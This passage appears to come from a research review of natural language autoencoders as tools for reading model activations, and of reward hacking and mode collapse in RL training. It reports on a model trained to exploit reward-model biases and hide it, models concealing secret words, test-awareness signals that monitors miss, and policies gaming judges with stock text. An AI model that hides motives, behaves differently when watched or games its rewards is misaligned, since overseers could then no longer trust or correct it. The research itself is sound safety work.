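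There is also direct evidence that words mostly keep their meanings. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations as early work on word analogies combined word vectors, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected answer ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted word. The descriptions would have failed this test if their words had swapped meanings wholesale. The released systems have the more ordinary problem of getting the subject roughly right and the details wrong.

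### How often descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of activations in Claude Opus 4.6 and compare them with the text Opus was processing. Claims about themes were right more often than claims that named people or gave specific details. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean records, for example, one description mentioned a Korean chronicle that wasn't in the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore recommends looking for repeated themes rather than relying on individual claims.

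Lek and colleagues separately measured how informative the descriptions were and how well the source text supported them. One language model received only the description and either answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the text's true continuation from ten options. Another received both the description and the text, and labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The table shows the results for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released.

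| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

These descriptions are far from generic, since a reader can nearly always match one to the right continuation. But the text doesn't support about four in five of their claims. Some of these claims may still be true, because the descriptions often predict what comes next, and a sensible prediction may count as unsupported just because the text hasn't reached that point.

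One example suggests how a false claim can help reconstruction. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but their endings resemble that of the real name, which may be enough to move the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

The studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased. An index that averages the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be highly correlated, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Differences in models and judges could explain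 the disagreement, but neither study found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

### How much the score depends on details

In principle, a false claim should mislead the reconstructor and lower the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns held only on average and varied a lot between texts.

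Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, replaced each with a false alternative, and measured the drop in a reconstruction score. The score runs from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match, and the unedited descriptions scored 0.84. Only 2.1% of the edits lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02. Paraphrasing whole descriptions had little effect on the score, but masking all the content words made it collapse.

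The 2% figure is a lower bound. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Several claims may also carry the same information, so that when one is changed, the others still supply it. Still, the verbalizer learns from differences in reward between descriptions of the same activation. If correcting a name barely changes the reward, training will do little to correct it.

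Some of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover information directly from the activations. After correcting for chance, the probes were about 6% accurate on specific facts and 18% on the general subject. If the details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write in specifics would have to guess them.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

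Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise an objection that would apply even if every claim in the text were true. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation is linked to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second explains what the activation does, but it raises the reward only if its wording brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false explanation that brought it just as close would receive the same reward.

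One argument that the descriptions are true is that editing them can change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made the model more likely to follow a request for an odd number when its instructions rewarded even ones.

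Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits reached states that affect behaviour, but argue that this doesn't confirm the descriptions of those states. In the second test, for example, the state could have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all three could have responded to the edit in the same way.

They are right about what the reconstruction score measures, but their paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't estimate how often explanations are wrong. The deletion test doesn't provide that estimate either, because it covered only claims about the text. They propose testing a sample of explanations by changing the activation and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. They also recommend that reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, mark untested explanations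 as hypotheses, and give the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate on the rest.

### What a monitor can learn from a description

People who monitor a model need to distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one. Denamganaï compares this with research on emergent communication, which studies the codes two models develop when they are rewarded for understanding each other. These codes can work perfectly for the two models but not for anyone else. They also contain only the distinctions the task requires, and reconstruction never requires a description to rule out a particular false account.

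To test this, Denamganaï had a language model write short, true accounts of each of 96 conversations, for example of what the user asked for. The same model then changed one or two claims in each account to produce up to eight false versions. A second language model received either the transcript or the autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation, and had to pick the true account. In an easier version of the task, the wrong options were accounts of other conversations.

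Some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran each test with evidence from the wrong conversation. When the evidence was a description of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the score was 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with one from the wrong conversation, where 1 is perfect. The right description therefore closed 12% of the gap between 0.563 and 1.

| Evidence | Score at picking the right conversation | Gap closed on altered accounts | Gap closed when the true account is paraphrased |
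|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Autoencoder's description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Probe on the activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% (could be chance) |

The descriptions were good evidence of which conversation the model was having but poor evidence of exactly what happened in it. Gemma-3-12B's descriptions did about twice as well on the altered accounts, closing roughly 25% of the gap.

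The transcript score was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only false accounts that a judge with the transcript had rejected. The test is also harsher than normal use, since it allowed only one description of one token, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise comparing descriptions across many tokens. The probe's weak results also suggest that the details may not be easy to recover from a single activation.

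In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to one option. A separate run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer, which the transcript couldn't reveal. A probe could use the activation to tell the two cases apart, so the information was present there. But the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and no monitor that relied on them closed more than 8% of the gap.

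Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) reported more favorable results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore contained information missing from the model's direct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not have needed the descriptions for this task.

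### What auditors found

The best evidence for the method comes from cases where a description suggested a cause that investigators could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The descriptions didn't need to be right in every detail to be useful here, because their repeated theme was right and the training data confirmed it.

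In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a controlled test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study, trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive. Agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

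That is a large relative improvement, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. When they could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the biases, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The verbalizer was a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation. Such knowledge could still help an auditor, but this possibility makes a successful audit weaker evidence that the description was faithful to the activation.

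The autoencoder's output also contained signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when the model didn't write that it did. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it.

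Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking only how artificial a prompt looked would respond in the same way. The percentages also depend on the procedure, which counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions showed awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these percentages only for comparison. In a blackmail scenario, the measure detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

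Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested a different kind of audit, which looks for what further training has changed in a model. They used models trained to conceal a secret word. For each one, they subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. On models trained to behave badly, the verbalizer did worse than the best existing methods but better than a baseline without access to activations.

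### More training and more input

Better reconstruction doesn't always make an autoencoder more useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing trained four versions for 500 steps each, and all their test scores rose in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the technique the model had used on a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions replaced details that helped reconstruction little with others that earned more reward but were less useful to an auditor.

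A true description can also reveal very little. When the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. Copying can therefore earn much of the reward without giving an auditor any information beyond the transcript. The copying did not noticeably hurt the test scores in this case.

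The improved autoencoder also receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a summary of activations at earlier positions. These changes, together with a short final phase of training for accuracy, raised most scores. They did not make the descriptions better at revealing whether a hint had influenced an answer. This may be because the activations contain little more information about the hint's influence, though Denamganaï's probe did find some in another model.

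### Rewards against confabulation

The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well. Bazzani and Mossing first penalized false claims throughout training, which reduced the number of false claims but made the descriptions vague and hedged. Given a text about an event run by Cornell University's Korean language program, the standard autoencoder wrongly attributed the event to Berkeley and Loyola. The one trained for accuracy described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The penalty therefore brought back a mild form of the generic output that reconstruction was supposed to prevent. *CCCaption* reported the same drift towards safe statements when it rewarded only correctness.

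They got a better result by adding the accuracy reward only for 50 steps at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with several likely continuations, then gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The reward gained the term

β(s − 5)/4, with β = 0.0213

Accuracy accounted for about half the variation in the reward, and the judge was instructed to give almost no credit to statements that were true but empty. Accuracy improved substantially, while a measure of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. The short training phase may have worked because it ended before the verbalizer's text became much vaguer, so its success doesn't show that the two rewards would stay in balance over a longer run.

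An accuracy reward also requires an outside judge again, and this judge can check only claims about the text. Lek and colleagues warn that checking descriptions against the source text during training could draw them away from what the activation contains. A verbalizer might learn to guess the text better without describing the model's internal state any better.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, keeps the reward tied to the activation but requires more of the description. In the earlier example, suppose the verbalizer wrote "recipe or tax" for the recipe and the tax form, and "football or astronomy" for the other two. Each description would rule out half the possibilities. But the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), so the best reconstruction would be the same as for a stock text, and the FVE would stay at 0.

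Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between recipe and football, "recipe or tax" now helps, because it rules out football. Flow-NLA can therefore reward information that ordinary reconstruction does not. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, the descriptions kept most of the gain in informativeness, while confabulation and writing defects grew less than under the original reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favors predicting the activation over being right about the text. The swapped-label argument also applies, since a reconstructor that had learned the swap could remove the noise equally well.

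Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for making claims that affect reconstruction. The reward rose, but a separate test of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

He then changed the model being described instead of the verbalizer. His method, RECAP, adds simple predictors while that model is being trained, so that chosen facts stay easy to recover from its activations. In the artificial scenes, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalizers were right only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without RECAP.

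The independent check that this makes possible may be the more useful result. On Pythia-160M, a newly trained probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, whereas a probe on the ordinary model fell to 51%, about chance. However, developers must choose the facts in advance and train the model to keep them accessible, so the method can't check claims that nobody anticipated.

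## Do KL penalties and diversity constraints prevent generic outputs?

A team can constrain the policy instead of building a better reward. A KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to those of the starting model. An entropy bonus or a diversity reward favors varied outputs for the same input. A third, much rarer kind of constraint favors outputs that differ from one input to the next, and only this kind directly targets how much the outputs depend on the input.

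### What a KL penalty holds back

A KL penalty penalizes the model for making a rare text common, but it doesn't change the judge's scores. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, the reward alone determines which one becomes more likely than the other. In the earlier dog and train example, the stock sentence started at 1% and still reached 99.6% under a weak penalty.

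*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, but the proof shows only that every output keeps a nonzero probability. *ProteinZero* (2025), on protein design, proves that a KL penalty prevents a model from putting all the probability on a single output. Both proofs still allow a captioner to write stock text 99.6% of the time.

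A hard limit on the KL divergence would protect against generic outputs better than a penalty would. If a stock text starts with a probability of 1%, keeping the divergence below 0.1 prevents that probability from rising above about 8%. An accurate caption that started at 1% would also be held to about 8%.

Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to its starting model on every input has nearly the same input dependence. They describe the result as qualitative, and the guarantee is very loose for long texts. For 64 inputs, outputs of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a divergence of 0.01, their formula bounds the change in input dependence at about 222 bits, although input dependence itself can't exceed 6 bits.

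*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that the KL penalty for collapsed reasoning grows with its length. It studies majority agreement and excludes the final answer from the update, so that training can't directly reinforce a shared answer. But the proof assumes that collapsed reasoning departs from the starting model at a fixed share of positions. A stock passage could incur a much smaller penalty if the starting model would readily continue it after the first few words.

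Experiments suggest that a KL penalty helps most when the reward is poor. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one retrained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. The policy did much better with the penalty when it was trained with the ordinary model, but better without the penalty when it was trained with the retrained one.

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the KL penalty easily led to training collapse, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. The policy still exploited the reward. It sometimes left its reasoning section empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs just repeated the formatting tags.

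A team can also update the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. But with a biased judge, each replacement raises the stock text's starting probability. In the dog and train example, five rounds at β = 0.1, each trained to its optimum, produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.02. The stock sentence's share would rise from 2.9% after the first round to 62% after the fifth.

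### Shared parameters favor widely accepted texts

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum leaves out the effect of shared parameters. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measures this effect with a small transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's error rate fixed.

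Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. The formula predicts that this proportion won't change at any β, because right and wrong accepted answers earn the same reward. In practice, it fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. The rise is uncertain, since the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below 12.8%. But at three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

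Training raises the probability of a wrong answer on each problem where it is accepted and lowers it on each problem where it is rejected. If the judge favors a stock caption for every photograph, no photograph pushes that caption's probability down. The experiment supports the earlier argument that a stock text can spread through shared parameters, although it used short answers to arithmetic problems.

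### How training loses variety with a correct judge

Training can reduce variety even when the judge makes no mistakes. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that always writes the same acceptable output gets the same reward as one that varies among all the acceptable outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can favor one of these equally rewarded policies over the rest. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the starting model with the rejected outputs removed and the others in their original proportions.

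A model may be unable to represent that policy. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't apply the rule directly.

| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
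| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

Repeating one symbol is the easiest way for this policy to pass every time. The policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, while the ideal policy's entropy is about 2.0. When Dymetman gave the policy both earlier symbols as input, so that it could represent the ideal, training still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

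This toy model has no inputs, so the experiment measures only the variety of outputs for a single task. With a grounded judge, the same process could leave a captioner with one accurate caption per photograph. The captioner would produce the same caption for all photographs only if the judge accepted that caption for every one.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes adjusting the rewards so that the optimum gives high probability to all high-quality outputs. This improved quality and variety in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. With a biased judge, however, the adjustment could count both the stock sentence and the matching caption as high quality. Giving them equal probability would cancel the caption's 90-to-1 starting advantage.

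Another proposal is to change the divergence used in the penalty. The usual penalty mainly discourages the policy from writing what the starting model would not, whereas the reversed divergence mainly discourages it from abandoning what the starting model would write. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that divergences of this second type improved accuracy both with one attempt per question and with several. Accuracy over several attempts reflects how varied the answers to one question are, not how much answers differ between questions.

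Reversing the divergence changes the optimum to

π(y) = βπ₀(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the dog and train example, this gives the stock sentence 91% at β = 0.01, compared with 99.6% under the usual penalty. Accurate captions keep a 9% share instead of 0.4%. At β = 0.1, however, the stock sentence gets 13% instead of 2.9%, because the reversed penalty does less to stop a rare text from becoming common.

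Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. Dymetman and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attribute the loss of variety largely to the usual direction. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more, and that both directions fail when used naively. Neither direction changes a judge's preference for a stock text.

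### Collapse from weak rewards

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues explain how a policy could stop using its input even if no text fools the judge. They split each update into a part that comes from the reward and a part that comes from the KL and entropy terms. For an input x, the size of the reward part, g(x), has an upper limit:

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) × √E‖s‖²

Var(R | x) is the variance of the reward across outputs for that input, and s is the change in parameters that would most quickly make a given output more probable. The limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If every output for an input earns nearly the same reward, the reward can barely change the policy. The KL and entropy terms don't depend on the reward, so they still act at full strength. Wang and colleagues argue that these terms gradually erase the differences between inputs.

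To test part of this account, the researchers sorted inputs into six equal groups by reward variance. The reward part of the update grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the KL and entropy part stayed flat.

The paper's main text describes the reward part as nearly vanishing on the lowest-variance inputs, but a figure caption describes it as substantial and almost free of useful information. The update could be substantial because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which cancels the variance factor in the formula and magnifies small random differences. Wang and colleagues prove that the noise in such an update, measured as squared error, has a lower limit inversely proportional to the reward variance.

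The claim that the KL term erases differences between inputs is less convincing. The penalty pulls the output for each input towards the starting model's output for that input, and the starting model's outputs usually depend on the input. The paper's theorem about closeness and its training curves also count against the claim. In those curves, input dependence stayed stable when KL or entropy regularization was used as the remedy.

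In principle, an entropy bonus is more likely to do this damage. Input dependence falls whenever the bonus adds more within-input diversity than total variety. The earlier captioner had 8 bits of total variety and 2 bits of within-input diversity, which left 6 bits of input dependence. If a bonus raises total variety to 9 bits and within-input diversity to 6 bits, input dependence falls to 3 bits.

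### Training on inputs with varied rewards

*RAGEN-2* addresses this by skipping inputs whose outputs all earn similar rewards. At each step, the trainer ranks the inputs by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the summed variance. If eight inputs have variances of 6, 3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, it keeps only the first two. In one experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 inputs out of 8. Skipping the others also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%.

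The table shows the highest success rate, in percent, that each agent reached without and with this filter. PPO stands for proximal policy optimization.

| Task | Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 12.9 → 28.9 | 12.1 → 21.1 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| FrozenLake (grid navigation) | 67.0 → 77.9 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 92.6 → 93.2 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 |
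| Countdown (arithmetic puzzle) | 97.9 → 97.9 | 95.7 → 97.9 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

The largest gain was for a 3B vision-language model that saw FrozenLake as images. Its success rate rose from 19.5% to 79.0%. Differences of a few points may be noise. Different parts of the paper report success rates of 13% to 17% without the filter and 24% to 38% with it for what seems to be much the same Sokoban experiment. The filter helped each time, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

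Training on only the half of the Sokoban inputs with the lowest variance gave a success rate of 29%, compared with 44% for the highest-variance half and 17% for all of the inputs. This counts against the explanation, because if low-variance inputs caused the damage, training on them alone should have been worse than training on everything.

The filter also helps only when reward variance differs across inputs. It raised success by 3 to 5 points in two settings where the variances differed widely, but lowered it by 5 points in a FrozenLake run where they were similar. Random rewards are another problem because they also increase the variance. When Wang and colleagues randomized moves in FrozenLake, the filter's advantage disappeared at 80% to 100% randomness.

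### High variance from a biased judge

A biased judge can also produce varied rewards. In the dog and train example, the judge scores a matching caption 0.7, the other image's caption 0.5 and the stock sentence 0.8. The next table gives the reward variance for groups of four captions.

| Captions in the group | Reward variance |
|---|---|
| Four matching | 0 |
| Three matching, one for the other image | 0.0100 |
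| Three matching, one stock | 0.0025 |
| Two matching, two stock | 0.0033 |
| Four stock | 0 |

Early in training, the filter would usefully favor groups that contain wrong captions. Once wrong captions became rare, the only groups left with any variance in reward would be those that mix matching captions with the stock sentence. The model would then train almost entirely on groups in which the stock sentence gets the highest reward.

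After a full collapse, every group would have zero variance, so the filter would skip them all. The filter skips an input's KL term along with its reward, so the KL penalty could no longer pull the policy back either.

The "Thought Process" run suggests an even stronger effect with a yes-or-no judge. Suppose half the outputs on a hard question are an empty opening that the judge accepts, and the other half are honest attempts that it rejects. That split gives the largest possible variance, so the filter would rank the question at the top.

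Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model might inflate the variance to exploit the filter. The dog and train example shows that the model doesn't need to do this deliberately. One could instead rank images by the variance of the corrected reward, which subtracts each caption's score on another image. This would remove the stock sentence's advantage, but the correction's drawbacks would remain. *RAGEN-2* doesn't test this ranking.

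### Rewarding variety for one input

An entropy bonus can favor stock text, because there may be more ways for a caption to praise itself than to describe a particular photograph accurately. Suppose a judge scores accurate captions 0.05 higher than self-praise, and the bonus adds 0.01 per bit of entropy. A policy that chooses evenly among four accurate captions has 2 bits of entropy and gets a bonus of 0.02. A policy that chooses evenly among 256 versions of self-praise has 8 bits and gets 0.08, so its total reward is 0.01 higher.

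The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that a fixed-weight entropy bonus doesn't reliably preserve variety.

Diversity rewards based on meaning don't give credit for paraphrases. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each prompt and used a classifier to decide which ones meant the same thing. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. In one of their examples, two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun. Each of those two differs in meaning from two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3, while the remaining two jokes keep their full scores.

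The model was Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 10,000 user prompts. The table shows its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4o to judge answer quality, and how many distinct answers the model gave to the same prompt on a separate test.

| Training reward | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
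| Quality × difference in meaning (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING improved quality and restored the variety that ordinary GRPO had removed. Part of the gain came from not dividing by the spread of the scores, since keeping that division lowered the number of distinct answers to 3.35. This fits Wang and colleagues' point about magnified noise.

On mathematics, the version of DARLING that counted new word sequences had an average accuracy of 22.5% with one attempt, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO and 26.9% for standard DARLING. The policy had learned to add text in other languages or remarks about how hard the problem was. The reward for variety had therefore produced generic text, since such remarks could go with almost any problem.

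All these figures measure variety among responses to one prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which also trains for quality and diversity together, likewise compares several responses to a single prompt. Neither reward depends on whether responses to different prompts resemble each other.

A reward like DARLING's could even help a stock caption while it is rare. Suppose a group contains one stock caption and three matching captions that the classifier treats as equivalent. The stock caption differs from the other three, so it keeps its score of 0.8. Each matching caption differs from only one of the other three, so its score falls from 0.7 to about 0.23. The stock caption's lead grows from 0.1 to about 0.57.

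The same reward would keep stock text from replacing accurate captions completely, because accurate captions become unusual when stock text is common. If a share p of a large group is stock sentences, the stock sentence earns 0.8(1 − p) and the accurate caption earns 0.7p. These are equal when p is about 53%, so training would tend towards a policy that writes stock text about half the time. Captions that mentioned different details from one another would earn more.

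A diversity measure can also miss a collapse onto a few outputs. The diversity term in *ProteinZero* represents each output as a vector and penalizes outputs whose vectors point in the same direction on average. Opposite vectors cancel out in the average, so a policy that alternated between two outputs with opposite vectors might avoid the penalty.

### Rewarding differences between inputs

A reward for input dependence targets stock text directly. The idea is older than these experiments: Li, Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2016 that used mutual information to stop dialogue models from giving replies such as "I don't know". One version of such a reward adds the following bonus to the judge's score:

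w × log [π(y | x) / average over x′ of π(y | x′)]

The bonus is large when the policy is much more likely to write a text for the input it describes than for other inputs, and w sets the weight of the bonus. In the dog and train example, the starting policy writes the matching caption with probability 0.90 for the correct photograph and 0.09 for the other. The average is 0.495, so the bonus is 0.60w. The stock sentence has the same probability for both photographs, so it gets no bonus. The matching caption therefore scores higher than the stock sentence when w is above about 0.17.

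But the policy can earn this bonus without describing anything. It could assign a different sentence of praise to each photograph, calling the dog picture "striking" and the train picture "superb". With 64 photographs, 64 such sentences would give the maximum input dependence of 6 bits. Swapped descriptions would also earn the full bonus, just as swapped labels allow perfect reconstruction.

Scoring captions with an independent image-retrieval model makes such private codes harder to use, but retrieval rewards can also encourage invented details.

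### Which constraint addresses which failure

| Failure | KL penalty | Variety for one input | Difference between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers one stock text for every input | Delays or limits it | Can help it while it is rare, but may stop a full takeover | Can outweigh the judge's preference |
| The policy repeats one accurate text for each input | Preserves some variety if strong enough | Addresses it directly | Does little |
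| Weak rewards let the policy drift away from its input | Helps preserve the starting model's input dependence | Can make it worse | Addresses it directly |
| Descriptions are specific but false | Does little if the starting model finds them plausible | Does little | Can reward them |

A team whose captioner produces stock text should therefore not raise the entropy bonus. A stronger KL penalty can give the team time to correct the judge, and a reward for descriptions that differ between inputs can keep stock text from earning a high reward. That second measure still requires a separate check of each description against its input.
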